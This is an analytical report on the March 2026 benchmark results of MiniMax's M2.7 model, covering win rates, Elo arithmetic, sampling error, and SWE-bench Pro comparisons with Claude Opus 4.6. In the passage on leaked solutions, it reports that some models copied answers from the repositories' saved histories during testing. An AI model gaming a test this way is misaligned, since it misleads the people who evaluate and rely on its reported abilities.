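# Benchmark results and independent rankings of MiniMax M2.7 in March 2026

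## The model and the ways it was scored

MiniMax M2.7 is a large language model that the Shanghai company MiniMax released on 18 March 2026. MiniMax built it mainly for agentic tasks, such as repairing software, searching the web and filling in spreadsheets, in which a model uses tools over many steps. The company reported that M2.7 scored higher than M2.5, which it had released five weeks earlier, on 22 of 23 tests, and that its coding scores came close to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a leading American model. Some outside testers ranked M2.7 near the top and others in the middle, partly because they measured different things in different ways.

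### The company and the model

MiniMax was founded in December 2021. It sells access to its language models and runs consumer products such as the video generator Hailuo AI. Its shares began trading in Hong Kong on 9 January 2026. MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) lists Yan Junjie as chairman and chief executive and reports 568 employees. Revenue in 2025 was $79 million, about 73% of it from abroad, according to Yicai Global's *MiniMax’s Stock Jumps After Chinese AI Startup's Annual Revenue More Than Doubles*.

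M2.5 came out on 12 February 2026 and M2.7 on 18 March. Both belong to a series that began the previous October, and they share one design. SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M2.5 / M2.7*, a reference page by a chip-industry research firm, lists the same layer, attention and expert dimensions for the two. Any gains in M2.7 over M2.5 therefore did not come from a larger model, and probably came from further training.

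M2.7 uses a "mixture of experts" design, in which most of the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) are unused for any given token (a word or part of a word). Each layer holds 256 small sub-networks, the experts, and a routing step picks eight of them for each token. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (Chen, Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the company's technical report, gives 229.9 billion total parameters and 9.8 billion active per token for the original M2, and "about 10 billion" active for M2.7. The total determines how much memory the model needs, and the active count roughly determines how much computing each token takes. MiniMax often says that its rivals activate ten times as many parameters, but this is a guess because the rivals' makers do not publish their counts.

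M2.7 reads and writes only text. It is a reasoning model, meaning that it writes out intermediate thinking before it answers. VentureBeat reported a price of $0.30 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, so a job that reads a million tokens and writes a hundred thousand would cost 42 cents. MiniMax's M2.5 announcement listed the standard version of that model at the same price for output but $0.15 for input, so VentureBeat's statement that the price was unchanged from M2.5 seems to be right only for output.

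M2.7 is no longer MiniMax's best model. M3 followed in the first half of 2026, and *MiniMax发布旗舰模型M4* (Liu, 2026) reported the release of M4 on 3 December. MiniMax says M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters, 66 billion of them active. M4 also handles more than text.

### The claim that M2.7 helped develop itself

M2.7 drew attention at launch for MiniMax's description of it as "our first model deeply participating in its own evolution", rather than for a score. That description is based on two separate pieces of work.

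One is a research assistant for MiniMax's researchers. An internal version of M2.7 built its scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions (some sources say "harness"). A researcher on the reinforcement learning team, which trains models by trial and reward, discusses an idea for an experiment with the assistant. The assistant then looks up the literature, starts the run, reads the logs, looks for bugs and fixes code, and people step in for the critical decisions. MiniMax says that M2.7 can handle 30 to 50% of this workflow, but does not say whether the percentage counts hours, steps or experiments. VentureBeat described the figure as a share of M2.7's "own development workflow", which is broader than MiniMax's claim about the daily routine of one team.

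The other is an experiment in which M2.7 worked without human help for more than 100 rounds on an in-house programming scaffold. In each round it reviewed failed attempts, planned a change, edited the scaffold's code, reran the tests and kept or reversed the change depending on the result. The improvements it found included better sampling settings, which control how random the choice of each token is, more specific working instructions, and a check that detects when the model repeats itself. MiniMax reports a 30% gain on internal tests.

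That is useful automation, but the 30% is hard to interpret. MiniMax gives no starting score, so performance could have risen from 20 to 26 or from 60 to 78. If the tests that decided which changes to keep also supplied the final figure, some of the gain comes from selection. As MiniMax describes it, the loop changed the software and settings around a model, not the model's parameters. The Decoder's *Chinese AI model MiniMax M2.7 reportedly helped develop itself* notes that OpenAI had recently made much the same claim about GPT-5.3 Codex, early versions of which helped its team find training bugs and evaluate test results.

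The 30% gain is also separate from M2.7's benchmark results. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models, and no rival model has a published score on the in-house tests used to measure the gain. The gain does not contribute to the main coding scores either, because MiniMax ran the coding benchmarks in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, rather than in the scaffold M2.7 had rewritten.

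### Weights and licence

A model's weights are its trained parameters, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model independently of its maker. MiniMax kept M2.7's weights closed at launch, which The Decoder noted was a break with its earlier models. The launch article still ranked M2.7 first "among open-source models" on a test of office work.

The weights appeared on the model-sharing site Hugging Face 24 days later, on 11 April 2026, according to NVIDIA's *MiniMax M2.7* (2026). Their licence was stricter than M2.5's, which was a modified version of the permissive MIT licence. AboutCode's *MiniMax Non-Commercial License 2026* (2026) reproduces the full text. Non-commercial use is free, but commercial use requires prior written authorization from MiniMax and a visible "Built with MiniMax M2.7" notice. Commercial use is defined broadly to include paid products, hosted services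 and fine-tuned versions of the model. A fifth clause expressly allows personal use, including coding on one's own machine, and non-commercial research by universities and non-profits.

The copy that a user pasted into a Hugging Face discussion soon after the release lacks that fifth clause, so MiniMax appears to have added it later. In the same thread, a MiniMax employee, Ryan Lee, conceded that "modified MIT license" was a poor description and said he had changed it. NVIDIA's page still has the old label. M2.7 is best called an open-weight model with a non-commercial licence.

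In March, outside testers could reach M2.7 only through MiniMax's own service, directly or through a reseller. From 11 April they could also test copies run by other hosts, which vary, so the date of a test matters when reading its results. Lee cited this variation as a reason for the commercial restriction, saying that hosts had served earlier MiniMax models with too much compression or the wrong prompt format, and that users had blamed the models.

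### The rivals

Five other models keep turning up in comparisons with M2.7.

- Claude Opus 4.6 was the top model of the American company Anthropic, and the one whose coding scores MiniMax most wanted to match.
- Claude Sonnet 4.6 was Anthropic's cheaper model of the same generation.
- GPT-5.4 was OpenAI's flagship.
- Gemini 3.1 Pro was Google's.
- GLM-5 came from Z.ai, another Chinese company, and VentureBeat described its reasoning as equivalent to M2.7's.

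MiniMax's technical report has scores for the Claude models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini, but not for GLM-5. The company says it used the strongest reasoning setting of each, which was "extended thinking" for the Claude models and "high" effort for the other two. Reasoning settings also complicate rankings, because many leaderboards list one model at several settings as separate entries, or model variants. A single model can therefore take up two or three places.

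### Task scores, head-to-head judgments and indexes

The simplest kind of result is a task score, which doesn't require an opponent. The tester gives the model a set of problems, checks each answer by a rule and reports the share that passed. SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of hard repairs and changes to real software repositories, works this way. MLE Bench Lite is similar. A model working alone enters 22 machine-learning competitions, and its score is the share in which it earns a medal by human standards. Comparing two models' task scores requires identical test conditions. Because models answer with some randomness, testers often average several runs, and MiniMax averaged four for SWE-bench Pro.

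Essays, slide decks and web pages have no answer key, so testers give two models the same task and have a judge pick the better output. On the public site LMArena, the judges are users who vote between two anonymous answers. In GDPval-MM, MiniMax's in-house test of office work, the judge is another language model, which records a win, a tie or a loss. M2.5 averaged a 59.0% win rate on that test against other mainstream models.

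A win rate is the share of such comparisons that one model wins. It doesn't measure margins, so a model that is slightly better every time wins 100%. It also depends on the opponent and on how the tester counts ties. A model with 50 wins, 30 ties and 20 losses has a win rate of 50% if ties count as losses, 65% if each counts as half a win, and 71% if the tester excludes them.

When many models meet in many pairings, testers usually convert the results into Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. The gap between two ratings gives the expected win rate:

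expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

If an invented model A has a rating of 1300 and an invented model B has 1200, the gap is 100 and the exponent is −0.25. Ten to that power is about 0.56, and one divided by 1.56 is 0.64, so A should win 64% of the time and B 36%. With a gap of 400 points, A should win about 91% of the time. Adding 500 to every rating would leave all the predictions the same, because only the gap counts. The prediction can still miss for a particular pair, because each rating sums up results against many opponents, and a model may do unusually well or badly against one of them.

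The third kind of result is a combined index, which merges several benchmarks into one number. The best known here is the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, run by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, on which M2.7 scored 50. An index is convenient, but it hides differences in performance on individual benchmarks. In a plain average of two tests, a model that scores 80 and 20 ties with one that scores 50 on both, though few buyers would consider them interchangeable. A model's rank is less stable than its score, since the model drops a place whenever a better one is added.

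Most of M2.7's launch figures are company-reported, meaning that MiniMax measured and published them itself. A company can report such scores honestly, but it chooses the benchmarks and the test conditions. In MiniMax's main table, 7 of the 23 benchmarks are the company's own internal ones, which are hard for outsiders to check.

### Why a scaffold changes a score

On an agentic task, the model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the result as text, and the model responds with the next step. The scaffold also sets the opening instructions, the available tools, the time limit and what gets deleted when the record of the work grows too long. In MiniMax's web-search tests, for instance, the scaffold deleted all earlier replies and tool results once the record passed 30% of the model's maximum context length. A poor search tool or a badly timed deletion makes a model fail tasks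 it could otherwise have done.

MiniMax's M2.5 announcement shows how much the scaffold can affect a score. On SWE-bench Verified, an older and easier relative of SWE-bench Pro, M2.5 scored 80.2% in Claude Code, 79.7% in a coding tool called Droid and 76.1% in another called OpenCode. (MiniMax also replaced the default instructions in Claude Code but kept them in the other two.) The 4.1-point spread across scaffolds is much larger than M2.5's lead over Claude Opus 4.6, which was 0.8 points in Droid and 0.2 in OpenCode.

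For M2.7's main coding tests, MiniMax ran every model in Claude Code except GPT-5.4, which it ran in Codex, OpenAI's own tool. Using the same tool removes one source of difference between models, but it doesn't guarantee a fair comparison because some models may work better with that tool than others.

M2.7 is particularly sensitive to whether a scaffold keeps its earlier thinking. MiniMax trained the M2 models to alternate between thinking and acting, with their earlier thinking kept in context. Some scaffolds delete that thinking after each step to save space. Chen, Li, Zhou and colleagues found that keeping it improved results across agentic benchmarks, most of all in web research and software engineering, but they don't say by how much. An outside tester whose scaffold deletes the thinking could get a lower score than MiniMax did, even if both marked the results correctly.

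## The 88% win rate against M2.5

On 18 March 2026, the day it released M2.7, MiniMax wrote on X that the model had an 88% win rate against M2.5. The Japanese news site GIGAZINE quoted the post, and Huge Magazine's *MiniMax Built a Model That Helped Train Itself* (2026) attributed the figure to the company's LinkedIn announcement. The figure spread without an explanation of how it was measured. On MiniMax's launch page at Product Hunt, a site where companies present new products, one commenter repeated the 88% and added "Mind-blowing."

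The 88% win rate does not appear in MiniMax's launch article, MiniMax's Hugging Face model card, or the evaluation chapter of *The MiniMax-M2 Series*. VentureBeat compared the two models at some length on launch day and did not mention it either.

MiniMax never disclosed what the tasks were, who or what judged the outputs, how many comparisons there were, how it counted ties, or whether both models ran in the same scaffold. Readers can't tell from the post, for example, whether a language model compared spreadsheets or MiniMax's staff compared chat answers.

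The 88% is not the share of benchmarks in MiniMax's table on which M2.7 outscored M2.5, though companies sometimes use "win rate" loosely in that sense. M2.7 scored higher on 22 of the 23 benchmarks, which is 96%.

### How MiniMax measured M2.5's 59.0%

MiniMax was more open about the 59.0% average win rate that it reported for M2.5 in February. That number came from GDPval-MM, which MiniMax built on the public part of GDPval, OpenAI's collection of office tasks. Two models do the same task in a scaffold that MiniMax wrote. A language model then reads every step each model took, along with the finished document, and judges both the document's quality and how professionally the model worked. MiniMax also tracked the cost of each task at vendors' list prices.

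MiniMax did not name the judging model or explain how ties count toward the average. In the text of the announcement, it described the opponents only as "other mainstream models".

The results seem to depend a good deal on the choice of judge and scaffold. M2.5 won more often than it lost in MiniMax's own test. But on GDPval-AA, the outside test by Artificial Analysis that also uses OpenAI's public tasks, M2.5 scores 35 in MiniMax's results table, below all four American models, which score between 41 and 58. Some of the difference may come from the opponents, since MiniMax's model card for M2.5 compares it with older models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

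The 88% may also come from GDPval-MM, but this is a guess, based on it being the only in-house head-to-head test that MiniMax described for either model. If so, a further problem is that MiniMax also used GDPval for training. Its researchers started with a usable subset of the GDPval tasks and generated a much larger set of similar office tasks from it. For work that a program cannot check, they chose training examples by comparing pairs of attempts on the steps taken and the final document, both of which the GDPval-MM judge also assesses. A model trained this way should do well on GDPval-MM, but the improvement might not fully carry over to other office work. MiniMax does not say how much of this data it had already used to train M2.5.

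### What 88% would mean

Without ties, M2.7 won 88 of every 100 comparisons and lost 12. The Elo formula, turned around, gives the rating gap for any win rate p:

gap = 400 × log10(p / (1 − p))

For 88%, the fraction is 0.88 / 0.12, or 7.33. The base-10 logarithm of 7.33 is 0.865, and 400 times that is about 346 points. The same calculation gives 63 points for 59.0%.

A 346-point gap is large for two models of the same size released five weeks apart, but it is not implausible for office work. Artificial Analysis's GDPval-AA ratings of 1494 for MiniMax M2.7 and 1203 for M2.5 imply a win rate of about 84% for M2.7.

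Ties could considerably change the Elo gap implied by an 88% win rate. Each row below is an invented set of 100 comparisons that a company could report as an 88% win rate. The last column gives the Elo gap when each tie counts as half a win, as is usual for ratings.

| How the company counts ties | Wins | Ties | Losses | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There were none | 88 | 0 | 12 | 346 |
| As half a win | 80 | 16 | 4 | 346 |
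| As losses | 88 | 12 | 0 | 478 |
| It leaves them out | 44 | 50 | 6 | 139 |
| As wins | 40 | 48 | 12 | 100 |

There is no sign that MiniMax counted ties as wins, which would stretch the meaning of "win rate". Leaving ties out is more common. If MiniMax did that, the 88% would describe only the tasks where the judge saw a difference. Those could be a minority, since a judge comparing two closely related models could easily find many ties.

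The number of comparisons determines the sampling error, which is how far the result could be off because the test happened to include some tasks and not others. For n independent comparisons, the usual 95% margin is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If the 88% win rate came from 100 comparisons, its margin of error would be about 6 points either way. The true rate could plausibly be from 82% to 94%, which corresponds to an Elo lead of about 263 to 478 points. With 1,000 comparisons, the margin would shrink to about 2 points and the Elo range to between 315 and 382. With 30, the margin would be about 12 points. The 100-comparison case is realistic because MiniMax's in-house test sets can be fairly small (one of its Excel tests has 100 problems).

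The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent. If MiniMax ran 100 tasks ten times each, it would have 1,000 comparisons but less precision than 1,000 different tasks would give. More comparisons also would not correct for a judge's fixed preference, such as one for longer documents.

The main problem is that nobody outside MiniMax knows what the test measured. Chance is a smaller concern, because if the company made 100 comparisons without ties, M2.7 was almost certainly better than M2.5 at whatever it tested.

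The two win rates can be combined only if the tasks and the judge were the same for both, because Elo gaps don't otherwise add up. Even then, 59.0% is an average over several opponents, some of which M2.5 may have beaten easily. Adding M2.5's 63-point lead over the average mainstream rival to M2.7's 346-point lead over M2.5 would put M2.7 409 points above that rival, with an expected win rate of 91%. That is hard to reconcile with MiniMax's launch article, where the company acknowledged that Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all rated higher than M2.7 on GDPval-AA.

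### Winning most comparisons with nearly the same score

A model can win 88% of comparisons while its task scores barely change. Suppose two models, Old and New, each attempt 100 programming tasks graded by automatic tests. Old passes 55 and New passes 56. Both models solve 54 tasks and both fail 43. New alone solves two, and Old alone solves one.

A judge reads each pair of answers and picks the better one. New writes tidier code and explains its changes more clearly, so the judge prefers it on 49 of the 54 tasks that both models solved. The judge also prefers it on 37 of the 43 that neither solved, because its failed attempts come closer to a solution. Adding the two tasks that only New solved gives it an 88% win rate, though its pass rate is just one point higher than Old's.

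Someone who has to read and maintain the code might find New much better, even though it would produce only one more working repair per hundred tasks.

The 88% win rate is very unlikely to come from pass-or-fail results on a benchmark like SWE-bench Pro, where M2.7 scored 0.8 points higher than M2.5. If a "win" meant solving a task that the other model failed, and MiniMax left out ties, M2.7 could have 88% of the wins and be only 0.8 points ahead only if the two models' results differed on about 1% of the tasks. Two attempts by the same model would probably differ more often than that. The judge must have compared quality, or the tasks must have been ones on which M2.7 improved much more.

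### MiniMax's scores for both models

There are many such tasks. The technical report's results table gives both models' scores on 23 benchmarks, listed below with the largest gains first. An asterisk marks MiniMax's in-house benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | M2.5 | M2.7 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Modeling Pro* | Build financial models in Excel | 33.8 | 57.0 | +23.2 |
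| MLE Bench Lite | Enter machine-learning competitions | 51.5 | 66.6 | +15.1 |
| GDPval-AA | Produce office documents | 35.0 | 50.0 | +15.0 |
| RISE* | Research questions on complex websites | 50.2 | 64.3 | +14.1 |
| MEWC v2* | Solve Excel championship problems | 49.8 | 63.3 | +13.5 |
| NL2Repo* | Write a whole code repository from a description | 26.6 | 39.8 | +13.2 |
| HLE | Answer very hard expert questions | 19.0 | 28.0 | +9.0 |
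| HyperTask* | Build software to about 100 requirements | 59.4 | 67.6 | +8.2 |
| Toolathlon | Work with many different software tools | 38.3 | 46.3 | +8.0 |
| AIME 2026 | Solve competition mathematics problems | 87.2 | 94.2 | +7.0 |
| AA-LCR | Answer questions about long documents | 65.0 | 72.0 | +7.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Complete tasks at a command line | 51.7 | 57.0 | +5.3 |
| MM Claw* | Do a personal assistant's tasks | 57.6 | 62.7 | +5.1 |
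| Wide Search | Collect many facts from the web | 70.3 | 75.2 | +4.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 85.2 | 89.8 | +4.6 |
| SciCode | Write scientific code | 43.0 | 47.0 | +4.0 |
| IFBench | Follow precise instructions | 72.0 | 76.0 | +4.0 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Repair software in several languages | 74.1 | 76.5 | +2.4 |
| BrowseComp | Find obscure facts on the web | 76.3 | 77.8 | +1.5 |
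| Multi-SWE-bench | Resolve issues in varied repositories | 51.3 | 52.7 | +1.4 |
| VIBE-Pro* | Build complete applications | 54.2 | 55.6 | +1.4 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Make hard repairs and changes to software | 55.4 | 56.2 | +0.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | Answer multiple-choice knowledge questions | 85.2 | 81.8 | −3.4 |

The median gain is 5.3 points, but the spread is wide. M2.7 improved most at office work, especially in Excel, and at some long projects it carries out alone. It improved very little at repairing existing software, where its scores on the three SWE benchmarks rose by 0.8 to 2.4 points. On a benchmark of, say, 700 tasks, 0.8 points is fewer than six tasks. An 88% win rate would therefore be much more plausible for office work than for software repair.

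MiniMax credits the jump on NL2Repo to new training data made from complete repositories. That is plausible, but VIBE-Pro, which also tests building software from scratch, rose by only 1.4 points.

The gains are also larger on MiniMax's own benchmarks, averaging 11.2 points on the seven in-house tests and 5.4 on the other sixteen. Four of the six largest gains are on in-house tests. This isn't necessarily improper, since a company writes internal tests for the skills it is trying to improve and should see its biggest gains there. But a buyer who needs the model for other work should probably expect a gain closer to 5.4 points.

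Some of the large changes are based on few results. MiniMax ran M2.7 through MLE Bench Lite's 22 competitions three times, for 66 attempts. The two scores match 34 and 44 medals out of 66, so the 15.1-point gain is ten more medals. The GDPval-AA values appear to be Elo ratings on a compressed scale. They aren't pass rates, so 15 points there are not equivalent to 15 points on MLE Bench Lite.

MiniMax also charted eleven benchmarks across the original M2, M2.5 and M2.7, and M2.7 scored higher than M2 on all eleven. The step from M2.5 to M2.7 accounts for 15.0 of the 16.0 points gained on GDPval-AA and 15.1 of the 26.6 on MLE Bench Lite, but only 1.5 of the 33.8 on BrowseComp. MMLU-Pro, the one benchmark where the score fell, is not among the eleven.

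### Problems with the M2.5 baseline

MiniMax has published different scores for M2.5 at different times, and M2.7's gains depend on which are used. M2.5 scored 69.5 on AA-LCR at launch, not 65.0. With the launch score, M2.7's gain falls from 7.0 points to 2.5, close to the 3 points that Artificial Analysis measured. Using launch scores would also reduce the gain on SciCode from 4.0 to 2.6, but it would raise the gain on IFBench from 4.0 to 6.0, because M2.5 scored 70.0 there at launch.

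The fall on MMLU-Pro may be a misprint. SemiAnalysis copied the two scores with the note "as printed", and M2.5's Hugging Face page lists 80.1 instead of 85.2. With 80.1, M2.7 would have gained 1.7 points. M2.5's GPQA-Diamond score in the same table is also 85.2, so somebody may have copied it into the wrong row. The 85.2 could equally be a real result from a different run, and MiniMax's table is the only one with both models' scores.

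If MiniMax didn't retest M2.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a change of scaffold could account for part of the 5.3-point gain. MiniMax ran the benchmark in Claude Code for M2.5's launch, but the technical report specifies Terminus-2 and a checked version of the tasks. According to the report, some baseline scores come from official reports. MiniMax doesn't say whether it retested M2.5.

Two comparisons with M2.5 are missing. MiniMax led its M2.5 announcement with SWE-bench Verified, but SemiAnalysis found no company-reported score for M2.7 on that benchmark. VentureBeat called M2.7's 97% "skill adherence", a measure of how reliably it follows long written procedures, "a substantial improvement over the M2.5 baseline", but MiniMax's launch article gives no M2.5 figure.

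MiniMax also chose which benchmarks went into the table, and outside testers found M2.7 behind M2.5 on two that MiniMax left out. Artificial Analysis measured an 11-point drop on τ²-Bench, and VentureBeat reported that M2.7 placed 19th on the coding test BridgeBench, where M2.5 had placed 12th.

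## Coding scores close to Claude Opus 4.6

M2.7 scored 56.22% on SWE-bench Pro, which MiniMax described at launch as "nearly approaching Opus's best level". In the results table of *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 57.3% and GPT-5.4 scored 57.7%. These gaps are small enough to be due to chance. But nearly all the models in MiniMax's table had similar scores on SWE-bench Pro, and M2.7 was much further behind Opus on some other coding tests.

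### How SWE-bench Pro works

SWE-bench Pro comes from Scale AI, a company that produces training data and tests for AI developers. Each task uses two consecutive versions of the code from a real software project, between which the project's developers fixed a bug or added a feature (Deng, Da and colleagues, *SWE-Bench Pro*, 2025). The model starts from the earlier version and has to make the same improvement.

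The developers' original change usually included new tests, small programs that check whether the code works. Deng and colleagues separated these tests from the rest of the change, which became the reference solution, or "gold patch". Both are hidden from the model, which gets a list of requirements and a description of the problem that human writers put together from the developers' discussions. If the tests require a function with a particular name, the description should include that name, since otherwise a correct solution could fail.

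The model then reads the code, edits it and submits its changes. The tester runs two groups of hidden tests on the result:

- "Fail-to-pass" tests fail on the old code and pass once the problem is fixed.
- "Pass-to-pass" tests already worked on the old code and check that the model hasn't broken anything else.

A model solves the task only if every test in both groups passes, so a partial repair earns no credit.

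The benchmark has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. Scale AI published 731 of them, kept 858 private to check for overfitting, and drew the other 276 from the private code of startups. Outsiders can run only the 731 public tasks, so MiniMax must have used those. Its score of 56.22% is consistent with this, since it equals 411 solved tasks out of 731.

The tasks are fairly large. Deng and colleagues left out tasks that need changes to ten lines or fewer, and the average reference solution changes 107 lines across four files. In the older SWE-bench Verified, 161 of the 500 tasks need changes to only one or two lines.

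A model may have seen the solutions to tasks based on public code during training. Deng and colleagues tried to reduce this risk by choosing projects with "copyleft" licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms. They hoped that AI companies would avoid training on such code. Results were still lower on the startups' private code. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* reports that in early runs, OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 23.1% of the public tasks and 14.9% of the private ones. Some of that drop may be because the startups' tasks are harder.

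### MiniMax's test conditions

MiniMax ran SWE-bench Pro on its own infrastructure and averaged four trials. It ran GPT-5.4 in Codex and every other model in Claude Code, where it replaced the default system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task.

Claude Code probably helps Anthropic's models, because Anthropic develops the tool and the models together. On Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, which tests how well models answer questions about a large codebase, Opus 4.6 scored 33.3 in Claude Code and 30.0 in mini-swe-agent, a deliberately simple scaffold. GPT-5.4 scored 40.8 in Codex and 36.3 in mini-swe-agent. If the effect is similar for software repair, both rivals gained a few points from their makers' tools, and M2.7 did well to come so close.

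Other choices may have favoured M2.7. MiniMax did not publish the instructions it used in place of Claude Code's own, and it could have refined them while testing its own models. M2.5 had also done better in Claude Code than in the two other tools MiniMax tried, so the scaffold may already have suited the M2 series.

GPT-5.4 may have been at a disadvantage for a different reason. MiniMax ran it at "high" reasoning effort, while Scale Labs used the higher "xHigh" setting.

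M2.7's training also resembled the test. MiniMax collected code changes from permissively licensed projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing software projects, and turned them into training tasks. For bug fixes, it rewarded the model for passing fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests, the same two groups that decide a SWE-bench Pro score. The licence requirement should exclude the benchmark's copyleft projects, so M2.7 probably didn't train on the benchmark's projects through this route, but it had a lot of practice at the same kind of task. Other companies may well train their models similarly.

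### Scores from Anthropic, OpenAI and the benchmark's makers

Opus 4.6's score depends a good deal on who measured it.

| Source of the scores | M2.7 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The MiniMax-M2 Series* | 56.2 | 57.3 | 57.7 | Claude Code, with Codex for GPT-5.4 |
| Each model's own maker | 56.2 | 53.4 | 57.7 | Each maker's choice |
| Scale Labs | – | 51.9 | 59.1 | mini-swe-agent |

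The 53.4% for Opus 4.6 comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding*, which reported the scores when Opus 4.7 launched. MiniMax's figure for Opus 4.6 is 3.9 points higher. This counts in MiniMax's favour, because using the lower number would have put M2.7 ahead.

Some published rankings put M2.7 ahead of Opus 4.6. A chart by Quesma (2026), dated 6 April, lists mostly self-reported scores and places M2.7 sixth and Opus 4.6 tenth, 2.8 points behind. Because each company tested its model in its own way, this is weaker evidence than MiniMax's comparison, which at least used the same scaffold for both models. Quesma's chart also gives 56.8% for GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model that MiniMax said M2.7 matched, which is 0.6 points above M2.7's score.

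MiniMax's score for GPT-5.4 matches OpenAI's, and its score for Gemini 3.1 Pro matches the self-reported one in Quesma's chart. Two exact matches would be unlikely if MiniMax had run both models itself. It may have copied the scores, as it says it did for some models on another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0. If so, the comparison with GPT-5.4 would mix two companies' test setups, and any effect of MiniMax's use of Codex would be irrelevant.

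Scale Labs has no score for M2.7. The newest MiniMax model on its leaderboard is M2.1, at 36.8%. Scale Labs ran M2.1 in a different scaffold than Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and it gave those two models up to 250 turns per task and no cost limit. GPT-5.4 led Opus 4.6 by 7.2 points on Scale Labs' leaderboard, compared with 0.4 in MiniMax's table.

Opus 4.6's score ranges from 51.9% to 57.3% across the three sets of results. That 5.4-point range is about five times the gap MiniMax reported between Opus and M2.7, so the choice of setup could easily decide which model scores higher.

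### Eight tasks out of 731

M2.7 solved an average of 411 of the 731 tasks and Opus 4.6 solved about 419, a gap of eight tasks, or 1.1 points. GPT-5.4's score corresponds to about 422 tasks, 11 more than M2.7.

The 731 tasks are only a sample of the repairs that Scale AI could have chosen, and a different sample would have given different scores. The formula for the 95% margin of error gives:

1.96 × √(0.562 × 0.438 / 731) = 0.036

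The margin is 3.6 points either way, or about 26 tasks. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* describes the same kind of calculation, and Scale Labs lists a margin of about 3.6 points beside many of its scores. M2.7's result is therefore compatible with a true rate from about 52.6% to 59.8%, a range that includes both rivals' scores.

This margin is for one model's score. Comparing two models is a bit more precise because both attempted the same tasks, and an unusually easy set would have raised both scores. The uncertainty comes from the tasks that one model solved and the other did not. If there are d such tasks, the 95% margin on the gap between the models is roughly:

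margin in tasks = 1.96 × √d

If M2.7 and Opus got different results on 100 of the 731 tasks, the margin of error would be about 20 tasks, well above the eight-task gap. The true difference could then range from a 3.8-point lead for Opus to a 1.6-point lead for M2.7. The gap would exceed the margin only if the models differed on 16 tasks or fewer, about 2% of the benchmark. Two models from different companies almost certainly differ more often than that.

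So the result doesn't show that Opus 4.6 is better than M2.7 at these repairs. They may still not be equal, since a test of this size could easily miss a real difference of two or three points.

### Why four trials don't solve the problem

Averaging four trials evens out the randomness in a model's answers, but all four use the same 731 tasks, so the average could still be too high if those tasks happen to suit M2.7.

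An invented example shows how little the extra trials help. Suppose M2.7 always solves 329 of the tasks, never solves 238, and has an even chance on each of the remaining 164. It then solves an average of 411 tasks, which is 329 plus half of 164.

For one trial, the margin is the 3.6 points calculated above. To find the margin for several trials, the variance has to be split into two parts. The total variance per task is 0.562 × 0.438, or 0.246. The even-chance tasks contribute 0.25 each, which averages out to 0.056 over all 731 tasks. This is the part that comes from the model's randomness, and four trials divide it by four. The other 0.190 comes from the differences between tasks and stays the same however often MiniMax repeats the test:

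1.96 × √((0.190 + 0.056 / 4) / 731) = 0.033

The margin falls from 3.6 points to 3.3. Even unlimited trials would only reduce it to 3.2. Doubling the number of tasks would reduce it more, to about 2.5 points with a single trial.

Few people care about these 731 tasks for their own sake. If the question were only which model did better on them, the choice of tasks wouldn't matter and only the models' randomness would count. In the example, the margin of error on M2.7's four-trial average would then be 0.9 points. The margin on the gap between M2.7 and an equally variable model would be 1.2 points, still slightly more than the 1.1-point gap that MiniMax reported.

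### Flawed tasks and leaked solutions

Many of the benchmark's tasks are also flawed, which sampling error does not account for. Later in 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of the 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 as suspicious. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken, while a separate review by software engineers, five per task, found 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

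Some of the hidden tests require details that the description never mentions, so a working solution can fail. Others check too little and let incomplete solutions pass. Some descriptions also leave out requirements or suggest the wrong behaviour.

OpenAI may have had a motive to criticize the benchmark, because its models had fallen well behind Anthropic's on it by then. But *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit posted on LessWrong, found that 15 to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable, for much the same reasons. Even the lower estimate is about 110 tasks, many times the gap between M2.7 and Opus.

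Broken tasks don't necessarily favour either model. If both failed all of the roughly 220 broken tasks implied by OpenAI's estimate, the eight-task gap would grow from 1.1 percentage points to 1.6 when measured on the 512 sound tasks alone. The larger worry is that a model can pass an unfair test if the answer was in its training data. A model that has memorized the original developers' code will use the right function name even when the description doesn't give it.

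There is some evidence that models have memorized SWE-bench Pro solutions. In February 2026, OpenAI recommended the benchmark in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* after finding that models remembered its solutions less often and less exactly than those of SWE-bench Verified, but it still found some cases. Anthropic's checks also flagged some SWE-bench Pro problems as possibly memorized, according to a footnote in *Claude Opus 4.7*, though Opus 4.7 kept its lead over Opus 4.6 when Anthropic excluded those problems. MiniMax reported no such check for M2.7.

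Models can also find the answer during the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' saved histories. Testers can prevent this by removing the later history from the copy the model works on. MiniMax doesn't mention whether it did so in its description of its test settings. Nothing suggests that M2.7 copied solutions in this way, but a handful of copied answers by any of the models would affect the comparison because the gap is eight tasks.

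### The other coding tests

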